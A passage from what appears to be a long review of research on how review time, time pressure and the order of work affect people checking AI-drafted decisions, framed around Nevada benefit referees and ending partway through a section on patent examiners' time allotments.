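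Longer reviews reduce accuracy when reviewers give too much weight to their own reading of the file. Of the 47 extra overrides with the better tool, only 20 are correct, so a referee who knew her own record would not have made most of them. The reviewer in the tally model, who gives the tool's record its proper weight, becomes more accurate overall as she reads. Telling reviewers how often their past overrides were right might therefore let an agency lengthen reviews without losing accuracy.

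A uniform minimum review time applies equally to drafts that are probably right and drafts that are doubtful. Rastogi and colleagues reason that a reviewer with no time can only accept the AI's answer, so joint accuracy starts at the AI's own and moves towards the human's with more time. More time should then help where people are more accurate than the AI and hurt where they are less accurate. Assuming that the AI's confidence shows which cases are which, they prove that the best way to divide a fixed total of working time is to give low-confidence cases as much as possible and high-confidence cases as little as the rules allow. They would still keep some review time for high-confidence cases, because an AI's confidence can be wrong.

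### When a minimum should help

Under these models, a minimum review time should improve decisions if the old review time was too short, the reviewer has knowledge the AI lacks, and the reviewer spends the added time on the case.

Whether the old review time was too short depends on how much accuracy was still improving at that point. In the first table, going from 10 to 25 seconds adds about ten points of accuracy, while an increase four times as large, from 60 to 120 seconds, adds fewer than five. If reviewers already read each file to the end, a minimum review time can only make them reread it.

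The second condition is that the reviewer has complementary knowledge, meaning information or skill that the AI lacks. For example, a referee may understand that an employer who cuts someone's shifts to nothing has in effect dismissed her, while the tool takes the word "quit" literally. Without such knowledge, the reviewer can't use extra time to correct the draft, and where the AI outperforms its reviewers, longer reviews may mainly add wrongful overrides. In the research that Lieder surveys, rewarding accuracy made people adjust further from an anchor only if they knew which way to adjust.

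A reviewer can disagree with a tool without having complementary knowledge. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) models which parts of a decision an expert should examine when there isn't time for all of them. In this model, the value of a human judgement depends on how much it varies in ways the AI's assessment doesn't predict, and on how much that variation matters to the outcome. If a tool always sets penalties two weeks too high, the referee will disagree with it every time, but the agency can simply subtract two weeks. A person does need to look at claimants' reasons for leaving work if the tool gives nearly the same assessment to all of them.

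They tested the method on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, dividing each review into ten aspects. Human judgements on three well-chosen aspects predicted reviewers' scores almost as well as judgements on all ten. The test probably overstates how well the method works, because a language model extracted the human judgements from the same kind of written reviews that accompanied the scores. Still, the result suggests that directing reviewers to the right part of a case could save much of the time that a uniform minimum review period would require.

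A lock can't guarantee the third condition. Suppose a rule raises the minimum from 10 seconds to 60, and reviewers spend only 15 of the extra 50 seconds on the case. In the first table, their accuracy rises to 84 per cent instead of the 94 per cent the rule-makers expected.

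## Experiments that made people wait

Several researchers have made people wait while using an AI's advice, mostly for ten to thirty seconds in short online experiments. In some experiments, the AI's answer appeared only after the wait (delayed display). In others, it appeared at once, but people could not move on until the time had passed (minimum review time). Several experiments found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had to wait. There is less evidence that they made better decisions overall, and few of the experiments separate the effect of the wait from the effects of other changes the researchers made.

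### Waiting before the answer appears

In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) found that slowing an algorithm down helped people judge how accurate it was. They questioned the assumption that software should always respond as fast as possible, and suggested that a slower response might be worthwhile when an algorithm helps someone make an important decision, such as whether to grant parole.

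*Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) reports online and in-person experiments in which people made simple visual judgements with advice from an algorithm. Those who waited longer for the advice followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, participants often said they used the wait to think about the task and to compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

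However, the effect on bad algorithms was the weaker of the two, and bad outputs are the main reason for requiring a review. The task also suited a short wait because someone looking at a picture already has all the evidence in view, while Nevada's referee has to read a transcript.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) treated waiting as a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve a similar purpose. It draws on the theory that people mostly judge by habitual shortcuts and reason slowly and deliberately only when prompted. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people with an AI adviser rarely analyse each piece of advice, and instead form a general view of the AI's competence.

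Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI, which was right 75 per cent of the time, suggested what to replace and with what. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. Each participant worked under two of several arrangements. In one there was no AI, and in two others its advice appeared immediately with an explanation. The remaining three were cognitive forcing designs:

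- a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the advice appeared;
- the advice appeared only if the participant clicked a button;
- the participant recorded an answer first, then saw the advice and could change the answer.

These are the results for the main choice, which ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Three forcing designs together |
|---|---|---|---|
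| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Wrong advice shown immediately lowered accuracy from 49 to 8 per cent. The forcing designs recovered a little under half of that loss, but accuracy over all questions did not differ significantly between these designs and immediate advice.

The likely explanation is that people also rejected more good advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. The averages in the table therefore imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72 per cent of the time if its advice appeared at once and about 67 per cent of the time under the forcing designs. The forcing designs raised accuracy by 19 points on the questions the AI got wrong and lowered it by about five points on the other three quarters, so the two effects nearly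 cancelled out. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time, the forcing designs would have lowered overall accuracy by two to three points.

It is hard to say how much the 30-second wait contributed, because Buçinca and colleagues give only combined averages for the three designs and report that the designs did not differ significantly from one another. That is weak evidence that they worked equally well, since the analysis covers 663 answers to questions on which the AI was wrong, spread over five designs, or roughly 130 per design. With so few answers, the wait could have done ten points better or worse than the design in which people recorded an answer first without the difference being statistically significant. The study therefore supports cognitive forcing in general more than a delay in particular.

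The benefits were also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by how much they enjoy demanding mental work, which psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient removed and the best replacement chosen) from 2 to 11 per cent among people high in this trait. Among the others, the share went from 3 to 6 per cent, but this change was not significant. Both groups improved at the main choice. But a mandate is meant mainly for reviewers who would not otherwise make the effort, and there was little sign that the forcing designs helped such people reach fully correct answers.

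### Waiting after the answer appears

Under a minimum review time, the AI's answer is on screen throughout the wait. Rastogi and colleagues tested this with 47 online workers, who predicted whether students would pass or fail a class using ten facts about each student, such as past failures, absences and weekly hours of study. After 15 practice cases with feedback, each worker judged 36 students with the AI's prediction in view. They had to spend at least 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds on each student, with nine students at each minimum.

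The researchers also planted errors that people had a fair chance of catching. In eight cases that the AI had predicted correctly, they reversed the prediction on the screen. Participants disagreed with 48 per cent of these planted errors when they had ten seconds, and with 67 per cent when they had 25. They disagreed with about 10 per cent of the other predictions however long they had. The extra time seems to have helped people catch the planted errors without making them more suspicious in general.

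But the 28 predictions that the researchers had not altered also contained errors. Rastogi and colleagues report that 21 of the 36 predictions shown on screen were right (58.3 per cent). The other 15 were wrong, and seven of those were among the unaltered 28. People who disagreed with only a tenth of the 28 must have accepted most of these seven errors, and more time did not make them disagree more often.

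When an agency tests its reviewers by reversing correct predictions, the facts of the case clearly contradict the seeded errors. An AI's own mistakes often occur because the facts are misleading, and those facts may mislead the reviewer too. If Nevada seeded its queue by turning correct approvals into refusals, its referees would probably seem better at catching errors than they are.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Each participant saw only two planted errors at each wait length. Rastogi and colleagues estimate that disagreement rose by about one percentage point per second, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8 points. That interval corresponds to an increase of 1.5 to 27 points over the 15 seconds between the shortest and longest waits.

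It is also unclear whether making people wait caused the improvement. The researchers had first run a shorter version of the study to see how long the task takes, and chose ten seconds as roughly the time needed and 25 as enough. Participants seem to have had to answer before the allotted time ran out. If so, the ten-second limit put them under pressure that the longer limits relieved. A referee whose manager lets her take longer would benefit in the same way without a lock. The experiment would then provide little evidence about a referee who has already made up her mind and is waiting for the button to work.

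Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, came closer to testing a mandatory wait on such people, because they imposed a pause on participants who were especially likely to accept the AI's answer. The participants, all with at least an undergraduate degree, answered 30 science questions with two options each. For each question, they gave their own answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, made a final choice and learned which option was correct. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

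People's trust predicted their mistakes. They followed wrong answers most often after reporting trust of 9 or 10, and rejected right answers most often when their trust was below 5. Srinivasan and Thomason found a similar pattern among doctors who diagnosed patients from written descriptions of symptoms. The doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower.

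In the experiment on pauses, participants who had just reported trust of 9 or 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's next answer before making a final choice. At that level of trust, participants with the pause followed fewer wrong answers and made more accurate decisions than those without it. This is among the best evidence for forcing people to wait, though each group had only 30 people and the researchers did not test the pause with the doctors.

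Srinivasan and Thomason also tried a delay before showing the AI's advice. When their trust was below 5, some participants saw a message for ten seconds saying that the AI was thinking. The researchers hoped this would stop people from dismissing good advice, but it made little difference. The participants had already studied the question and chosen an answer before the delay began, so waiting gave them nothing new to consider.

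The ten-second pause came at a more useful moment, after participants had given their own answer. The analysis covers only questions on which the AI disagreed with that answer, so participants knew there was a conflict and had time to weigh it. A referee who opens the file and the draft together may never notice a conflict. The result supports pausing after an independent judgement, but it is less clear that a pause alone would help as much.

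A law would probably impose the pause on every case, which Srinivasan and Thomason did not test. They did compare constant and selective use of another measure, in which the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. Giving these reasons only when trust was high worked better than giving them every time. With an overconfident AI, giving them every time led to worse decisions at high trust than never giving them. The researchers suspect that people stop examining such reasons closely when they always appear. A pause on every case could lose its effect in the same way.

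An agency would find it hard to impose the pause only when trust is high, because it would need to know how much each referee trusts the tool. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from earlier interactions, such as how often the AI had recently been right. None scored above 0.5 at detecting high or low trust, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The agency could ask referees directly, as the researchers did, but a referee who learns that answering "9" triggers a ten-second wait may start answering "8" to avoid it.

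### More time for doubtful cases

Many systems already calculate an AI's confidence, so it is easier to obtain than a reviewer's trust. Rastogi and colleagues proposed giving the most time to cases where the AI is unsure, and tested this in a second experiment with 479 people, again on students' results. This time the AI used seven facts about each student while participants saw ten, so that people had information the AI lacked.

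Each person judged 40 students. The AI had low confidence in half of its predictions and high confidence in the other half. The five groups differed in how much time they had and in what they saw:

| Group | Seconds per case | Correct on all cases | Correct when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Equal time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
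| More time when the AI was unsure | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The AI alone was right 60 per cent of the time. Allocating time by confidence made almost no difference unless participants were also told whether the AI's confidence was low or high. Participants who were told corrected significantly more of the errors the AI made when its confidence was low. But those errors made up only about a quarter of all cases, so correcting six or seven per cent more of them would raise overall accuracy by less than two points. The difference in overall accuracy between this group and the others was not significant.

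The gain may also have come from the confidence label alone. Telling people that the AI is unsure gives them a reason to doubt it, even if they have no extra time to act on that doubt. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the label's effect from that of the timing, because no group saw the label and had equal time for every case.

When the AI was unsure and wrong, people who had no AI were right 61.8 per cent of the time after 25 seconds. People who had the same facts and the same amount of time, but could also see the AI's prediction, were right only 37.5 per cent of the time. In this experiment, at least, 25 seconds was not enough to undo the effect of seeing the wrong answer first. This is an argument for putting any mandatory wait before the output appears.

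Participants who got more time when the AI was unsure, but did not know why, also agreed less often with its high-confidence predictions. They agreed 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 88 per cent in the groups with equal or random time. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these participants came to distrust the AI because they spent most of their time on its weakest predictions. Explaining the allocation reduced the problem. If an agency sends only doubtful drafts for long review, its referees might likewise come to distrust the good ones.

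More time on the confident predictions would probably not have helped either. When the AI was confident and wrong, people working without it were right only 29.8 per cent of the time, so people had little knowledge they could use to correct it.

### What people do while they wait

In the essay experiment by Su and colleagues, most of the people whose AI help unlocked on a timer had not written a position and a supporting argument by the time it unlocked. Elapsed time was therefore a poor sign of engagement, but this result does not show whether the engagement was useful.

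To find out, Su and colleagues gave everyone a second task to do without AI. Participants had to find the errors in eight short AI-generated passages based on the sources for their essay on the four-day working week. Half of the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion that it did not support. This task is closer to reviewing than essay writing is.

The groups judged between 61.6 and 66.4 per cent of the passages correctly, with no significant differences. People who had unlocked the AI by engaging with the essay were faster, taking 17.4 minutes on average, compared with 20.3 for the timed group and 22.2 for people who had the full chatbot from the start. Su and colleagues suggest that the engagement group had done more of the necessary thinking while writing. Over both tasks, that group saved no significant amount of time, because they had spent longer on the essay than the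 people with immediate access.

Su and colleagues recruited the timed group later than the engagement group and separately, so the difference of about three minutes between them may partly reflect who signed up. A software fault also stopped the timer at 20 minutes, and 14 of the 94 people in the timed group never received the unlock they were due. Another 12 submitted their essays before their unlock was due, so over a quarter of the group missed a scheduled unlock. People in the group could also use a coaching chatbot during the delay, so they were not waiting idly.

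For a review rule, the two groups' equal accuracy matters more than their difference in speed. People who were required to engage were not measurably better at finding errors afterwards than people who were made to wait. But the test came after the AI-assisted task was over, and nobody had to decide during the wait whether to accept an AI's answer, as a referee would.

People rarely mention using short delays to think. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* reports an experiment in which 240 people did writing or advice tasks with a chatbot that began to answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Of those who noticed a delay, 140 gave written answers about how it had affected them. Only five described using the time productively, for example to plan the next question or reread the instructions. About 45 per cent described little or no effect. The participants Park interviewed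 had used their waiting time better, perhaps because they had a picture in front of them and an estimate to make. If so, a delayed display will work best when the reviewer has the file open and a specific question to answer about it.

Office workers also have more distractions than participants in an experiment. Srinivasan and Thomason told participants not to leave the browser tab, showed a warning whenever they left it, and paid ten cents for each correct final answer. Their participants had a reason to use the ten-second pause and little else to do during it. A referee under a ten-minute lock has an inbox, a queue and often no reward for finding an error. Most participants in these experiments also worked for only 15 minutes to an hour, which is too short to show whether a referee still uses the wait after several months.

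### What people infer from a delay

People also draw conclusions about the AI from how long it takes. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans ran seven studies with 1,928 people for *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (2020). In several of them, participants imagined predicting students' success or a company's sales with help from a colleague or an algorithm. They read that the prediction had come "immediately", for instance, or "after a long pause", and rated how accurate they thought it was.

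Participants judged a colleague's slow predictions to be better than fast ones, with average ratings of 4.85 and 3.34 on a seven-point scale in one study. For an algorithm, they rated slow predictions slightly lower than fast ones, at 4.69 and 4.91. Efendić and colleagues attribute this to beliefs about difficulty. Participants took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases, but most believed that predicting sales is hard for a person and easy for an algorithm, so they gave only the colleague credit for the effort. When the researchers described a prediction as very difficult because little information was available, participants judged slow predictions to be more accurate than fast ones.

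The effect of slowness also grew with experience. In a study of football predictions, each participant read about an algorithm that was either always fast or always slow. The slow algorithm's rating was 0.44 points lower than the fast one's on the first prediction and 0.78 points lower on the twelfth. These participants read about delays rather than experiencing them, so the studies measure beliefs about slow software more than behavior after waiting.

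People seem to think better of a chatbot's answers after a delay. In the experiment with 2, 9 and 20-second delays, they rated the answers as more thoughtful after 9 and 20 seconds (averaging 6.09 and 6.11 out of seven) than after two (5.76). They also found the answers more useful after nine seconds than after two. Their trust in the information did not change, nor did the number of prompts they sent. Among those who noticed a delay, 31 per cent thought the AI was deliberating and 14 per cent suspected a technical problem. The delay was artificial, so it did not improve the answers.

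The two results fit together if people consider writing and advice harder for software than calculating a forecast. Many have also used chatbots with a slower mode that reasons for longer before it answers. With a tool like Nevada's, which drafts rulings in prose, a referee who waits ten minutes for a draft may assume that the software was studying the transcript, and so trust the draft more than if it had appeared at once. Buçinca and colleagues told participants that the AI was processing the image, which could have encouraged the same assumption.

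An agency could avoid this by telling referees that the draft is already finished and that the delay is meant for reading the file. Rastogi and colleagues came closest to testing such a notice when they showed some participants confidence labels, and only those participants made noticeably better use of the extra time.

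## Experiments on time pressure and the order of work

The waiting experiments delayed people who might otherwise have moved on. Other researchers have instead hurried people, with a deadline, a visible clock or a busier queue, to see how far they would follow an AI's advice. The two kinds of experiment can produce different results because they affect different people.

Suppose one of Nevada's referees is careful and wants eight minutes for each draft, while a hasty colleague wants thirty seconds. A five-minute quota cuts the careful referee's review short by three minutes and doesn't affect the hasty one. A ten-minute lock makes the careful referee wait two minutes longer than she needs, and the hasty one nine and a half. An experiment showing that deadlines do harm is therefore evidence about reviewers who want to check and can't. It supports allotting more time, but we can learn little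 from it about whether the hasty referee would read the transcript while the button is locked.

Researchers disagree about how consistently time pressure increases reliance on automation. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of reliance on AI, treats the effect as reliable enough to use in testing that measure. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe the findings as mixed, because people in some studies relied less on automation when time was short.

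### A clock on the screen

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked online workers to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking combinations of symptoms to medicines. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. Some participants saw its recommendation from the start, with a short explanation. Others gave their own answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their minds. A third group had no AI, and a fourth had a random mix of the three arrangements.

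In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half the arrangements added a countdown for the whole session and a 60-second timer for each alien. The 60-second timer turned red at zero and kept counting into negative numbers. People could still answer after it reached zero, so the pressure came entirely from seeing it.

| | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
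| No AI, no clock | 86 | 66% | – |
| No AI, clock | 44 | 51% | – |
| AI's answer first, no clock | 76 | 77% | 41% |
| AI's answer first, clock | 41 | 74% | 59% |
| Own answer first, no clock | 79 | 79% | 36% |
| Own answer first, clock | 55 | 76% | 44% |

Overreliance here means giving the same answer as the AI when that answer was inferior or wrong. Time pressure raised it by a statistically significant 18 points among people who saw the AI's answer first, and by a marginally significant eight points among those who answered first. The difference between the two increases could be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of four or five points. But under time pressure, people who saw the AI's answer first overrelied significantly more than those who answered first.

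An employer could use the same table to argue for short reviews. Under time pressure, people with the AI's answer on screen worked almost twice as fast and lost only three points of accuracy, while people without AI lost 15. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing the answer first gives a better trade-off between accuracy and time under pressure. However, the scoring penalised overreliance only lightly, because an inferior medicine earned half marks. If the 18-point rise in overreliance applied equally to inferior and wrong recommendations, it could have lowered accuracy by at most about five points. The same errors could matter more in benefit decisions, where a claimant who is wrongly refused gets no partial payment.

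In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the clock on and off between five-minute blocks. Among people who saw the AI's answer first, overreliance did not differ significantly: it was 51 per cent without the clock and 56 per cent with it. People who had worked under the clock probably kept hurrying after it disappeared. An agency that lifts a five-minute quota might similarly see little change at first and conclude too soon that time doesn't matter. The experiment was too short to show how long the habit lasts.

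Some people also relied on the AI consistently more than others. In the main experiment, being in the more reliant half of participants during the first ten minutes predicted being in it during the last ten, with or without the clock. Answers to personality questions predicted this only marginally. Swaroop and colleagues report that the more reliant people answered faster, which would fit the observation that careful reviewers take longer. But the reported correlations, −0.04 and −0.02, are far too small to be significant with about 130 people in each group, so either the figures or their labels are probably wrong.

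People who rely more on the AI may gain the most from answering first. Among participants who worked under time pressure with a mix of arrangements, the more reliant half scored 55 per cent on hard puzzles when they saw the AI's answer first and 70 per cent when they gave their own answer first. The less reliant half did about as well either way and were faster when they saw the AI's answer first. This was an exploratory analysis of a small group. If the result holds up, an agency could use seeded errors to find the referees who accept the AI's answers too readily and change the order of work only for them.

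### A busier queue

A long queue can create pressure without any deadline. *Algorithm Reliance* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2026) studied this in a laboratory experiment with roughly 400 participants (University of Michigan, *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*). Participants recommended jokes to simulated customers. They saw each customer's ratings of four jokes and chose one of eight others to recommend, with or without an algorithm's suggestion. In the busy condition, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average over five rounds of five minutes (online appendix, *Algorithm Reliance, Fast and Slow*). Pay depended on how much the customer liked the joke and how long they waited for it, including time in line.

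People were more willing to take the algorithm's advice when the queue was busy and when the algorithm was good. Compared with people working without an algorithm, they made better recommendations with the better of two algorithms and slightly poorer ones with the worse. The extra reliance that comes with a busy queue therefore improves recommendations when the algorithm is good, but risks making them worse when it is poor.

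Customers got through sooner with an algorithm than without one only when the queue was busy and the algorithm was good, although participants would have earned more by working faster in every condition. Participants spent time deciding whether to use the advice. They spent less time on this in the busy condition with the better algorithm, and they worked especially fast in the later rounds, when they increasingly accepted the suggestion by default.

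That shift happened within half an hour. Referees who use the same tool for months would have far more opportunity to develop the habit, and their managers might encourage it. In *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), an earlier version of the work, Snyder and colleagues found that describing the algorithm's benefits in general terms increased reliance. Training that promotes the tool could therefore add to the effect of the queue.

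Recommending jokes is very different from deciding benefit claims. A bad joke does the customer little harm, and participants shared in the gain from a good one. They also earned a bonus for speed on every customer, whereas a referee with a quota has only an indirect incentive to work fast.

### Working alone before the AI is available

Swaroop and Snyder both studied quick choices between listed options. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, used a longer task that resembles a referee's work with a file. Their 393 online participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a settlement from a company that had contaminated the city's water. In return, the city would drop its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay explaining their decision.

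They had either 10 or 30 minutes. A chatbot that could answer questions about the documents was available in the first third of that time, throughout, in the last third or not at all. Essays gained a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on a document's trustworthiness, and lost points for inventions, repetition and writing errors. These are the average scores:

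| Chatbot available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

With 10 minutes, both groups that had the chatbot from the start scored significantly higher than the group that got it late. With 30 minutes the order reversed, but the differences were about one point and only a trend. The well-supported finding is that extra time helped people more when they began alone. Those people gained three or four points, while those who began with the chatbot gained about one or less.

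The late group's gain looks especially large because the group started so low. In the short version, its members had the chatbot for only about the last three minutes, and 38 per cent of them often couldn't use it effectively. The group without a chatbot didn't have this problem and still gained three points.

Zhi and colleagues found that, with 20 more minutes, people who began without the chatbot added about two valid arguments that it had not given them. People who had the chatbot throughout added almost none (0.07), even though their essays in the long version contained only 4.42 valid arguments on average and the chatbot's answers contained 6.73. They also remembered less of the documents than people who never had the chatbot, and were worse at judging which ones to trust.

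The chatbot was still useful to people who had already written something. With 30 minutes, the group that got the chatbot late made about as many arguments as the group without it, but their essays were less one-sided. Eight people who had argued only against the settlement added an average of 2.22 arguments in its favour once the chatbot became available. A referee who has drafted her own reasons for refusing a claim could likewise use an AI's draft to find what she left out.

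The experiment doesn't show how much time is enough. In a pilot without a time limit, people took about 20 minutes, so 10 minutes was about half the time they wanted and 30 minutes was more than they wanted. Some or all of the gain may have come from removing time pressure, and only the rest would support making people stay longer than they want to. The essay task also didn't test whether people catch a machine's mistakes. Zhi and colleagues found no case in their trials where the chatbot misrepresented a document, and its users had no proposed ruling to accept or reject.

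### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

These results seem to support the common advice to decide before seeing the AI's answer, which the EDPS also suggests to auditors. Unlike a delayed display, this design doesn't require a timed wait.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on holding back an AI's advice. Online participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5 per cent of the time. None of the arrangements that held back the advice significantly improved overall performance compared with showing it at once.

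In one experiment, 80 people comparing pairs of faces could press a key to see the AI's verdict, and did so for about 27 per cent of the pairs. They were more likely to follow a verdict they had requested, whether it was right or wrong. When they didn't request it, they made fewer mistakes on pairs the AI had got wrong and more on pairs it had got right, so the effects roughly cancelled out. In another experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict and could request the AI's estimate of how similar the two faces were. They usually requested it when they already doubted the verdict, and then rejected more of the correct verdicts.

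The last experiment, with 86 people, came closest to the common advice. Participants judged each pair alone and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted theirs, after which they could change their answer. The figures imply that about 883 of every 1,000 first judgements were right. The AI contradicted 98 of the wrong judgements, and people corrected 58 of them. It also contradicted 56 of the right ones, and people changed nine of those to wrong answers. That left 932 right. People could tell good objections from bad ones, since they accepted 59 per cent of the good ones and 16 per cent of the bad ones.

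Showing the verdict alongside the photographs produced almost as many right answers, but different mistakes:

| Share of all decisions | AI's verdict shown at once | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person rejected its verdict | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| AI wrong, person followed its verdict | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| AI wrong, person had made the same mistake alone | – | 1.9% |
| All wrong decisions | 7.7% | 6.8% |

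Kokje and colleagues conclude from the three experiments together that holding back advice reduces overreliance but leads people to reject more good advice. The final decisions in this last experiment show nearly the reverse. People who judged first made fewer wrongful overrides, but they left more of the AI's errors in place (2.8 per cent of decisions against 2.1) because they sometimes made the same mistake on their own and nothing prompted them to look again. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because there were only three wrong verdicts per person in each arrangement.

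This is a reason for Nevada not to close a case whenever the referee and the draft agree. If both have missed page 14, a wrong refusal would go out immediately.

The alien puzzles gave a similar result for accuracy. Without the clock, people who answered first scored 79 per cent and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 77 per cent. With the clock, the scores were 76 and 74 per cent. Neither difference was significant. In the experiment with photographs of meals, cognitive forcing also left overall accuracy about the same. Judging first changes which mistakes people make more reliably than it reduces the number of mistakes.

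Recording a provisional decision before seeing the AI's answer may not take much extra time. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists used an AI tool to look for abnormalities in X-rays, and recording a provisional decision first did not lengthen their work. In the alien puzzles, answering first took three seconds longer without time pressure and 14 seconds longer with it. The extra step thus seems to add the most time when reviewers are already rushing, which is also when seeing the AI's answer first produced the most overreliance.

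Extra time after the AI's answer appears can have a different effect from extra time before it. Swaroop and colleagues describe an earlier study by Cao and others that varied the two separately. Giving people less time before their first judgement did not consistently make them rely more on the AI. People who had less time to reconsider after seeing its advice usually relied on it less, perhaps because they kept their first answer. More time at that point may therefore let people adopt the AI's view, which helps only if the AI is right.

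Whether more time helps seems to depend on what the reviewer does before seeing the AI's answer. If Nevada gave each claim ten more minutes, the best-supported use of them would be for the referee to read the transcript and write a provisional ruling with reasons before seeing the AI's draft. The writing matters as well as the order, because some people in the timed-unlock study had written nothing by the end of the delay.

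### What students and online workers cannot show

Most participants in these experiments were online workers doing an unfamiliar task for less than an hour. Swaroop and colleagues point out that people solving new puzzles may already be thinking carefully, so making them answer before they see the AI's advice may help them less. A referee who has decided thousands of claims is more likely to be working from habit. She may also know things that are in neither the file nor the tool, whereas participants treating the aliens had all the symptoms and rules on the screen.

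Professional experience seems to protect people somewhat from wrong advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* compares medical students and primary-care doctors on an index of automation bias, where values above 1 mean the AI misled people towards the wrong diagnosis. The index was 1.4 for students and 0.9 for doctors with at least 11 years of experience. But the protection can be weak. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced.

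Rosbach and colleagues varied the time available, which neither of those comparisons did. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with an AI's estimates at least two weeks later, with a time limit on half of the images each time. Like the online workers, they did worse under time pressure without the AI, and its help made up for part of the loss.

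They also relied more on the AI when time was short, but they did not abandon correct estimates for wrong ones more often. The rate of such reversals was about 7 per cent overall, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth under the time limit. The online workers, by contrast, had copied bad answers more often under time pressure. The difference may come from expertise or from the task, since a percentage can be slightly or badly wrong while a choice of medicine has only a few possible outcomes.

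Referees who had more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. That is a reason to expect time pressure to affect experienced referees less than online workers, but not a reason to expect no effect. It also assumes that experience brings skill, which isn't true of every kind of review. Kokje and colleagues cite research showing that people who compare faces for a living are no better at it than anyone else. For such work, the results from online participants may apply fairly well to professionals, although none of these participants had a manager, a daily quota or a year's experience of the same tool being right.

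## What happened when patent examiners and other officials had less time

US patent examiners work under managers and quotas for years, and the Patent Office gives them less time per case with each promotion. They don't review AI outputs, but records of more than a million real decisions show what happened as their allotted time shrank.

Such records avoid much of the problem with comparing fast and slow officials. If an employer changes how much time an official has for each case and she keeps getting similar cases, neither her character nor the kind of cases she gets explains a sudden change in her decisions. But anything else that changed at the same time, such as her pay or supervision, could still explain it.

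### Less time with each promotion

An examiner reads an application, searches earlier patents and publications, and decides whether the invention is new and not obvious. She can reject the application as not new by citing one earlier document that describes the invention. Rejecting it as obvious takes longer, because she usually has to combine several documents and explain why a skilled person would have put them together. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't set out a reason for rejecting it must grant the patent.

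Examiners spend 19 hours on an application on average, including exchanges with the applicant's lawyer, according to *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014; published in an economics journal in 2017). The Patent Office sets the expected hours by technical field and pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by roughly 10 to 15 per cent. These hours are not strictly enforced, but the limit does seem to matter to examiners. In a 2010 report commissioned by the Patent Office, a junior examiner described "essentially fighting for my life" instead of doing what seemed right.

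Frakes and Wasserman collected 1.4 million patent applications filed since March 2001 and decided by July 2012, and tracked about 9,000 examiners as they were promoted. Supervisors assign applications within a technical group roughly at random, so a promotion shouldn't bring an examiner better inventions. The table gives the hours for one of the most complex fields, artificial intelligence, and the change in grant rates across all fields.

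| Pay grade | Hours per application (artificial intelligence) | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 | The same, adjusted for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 2.8 points | 1.2 points |
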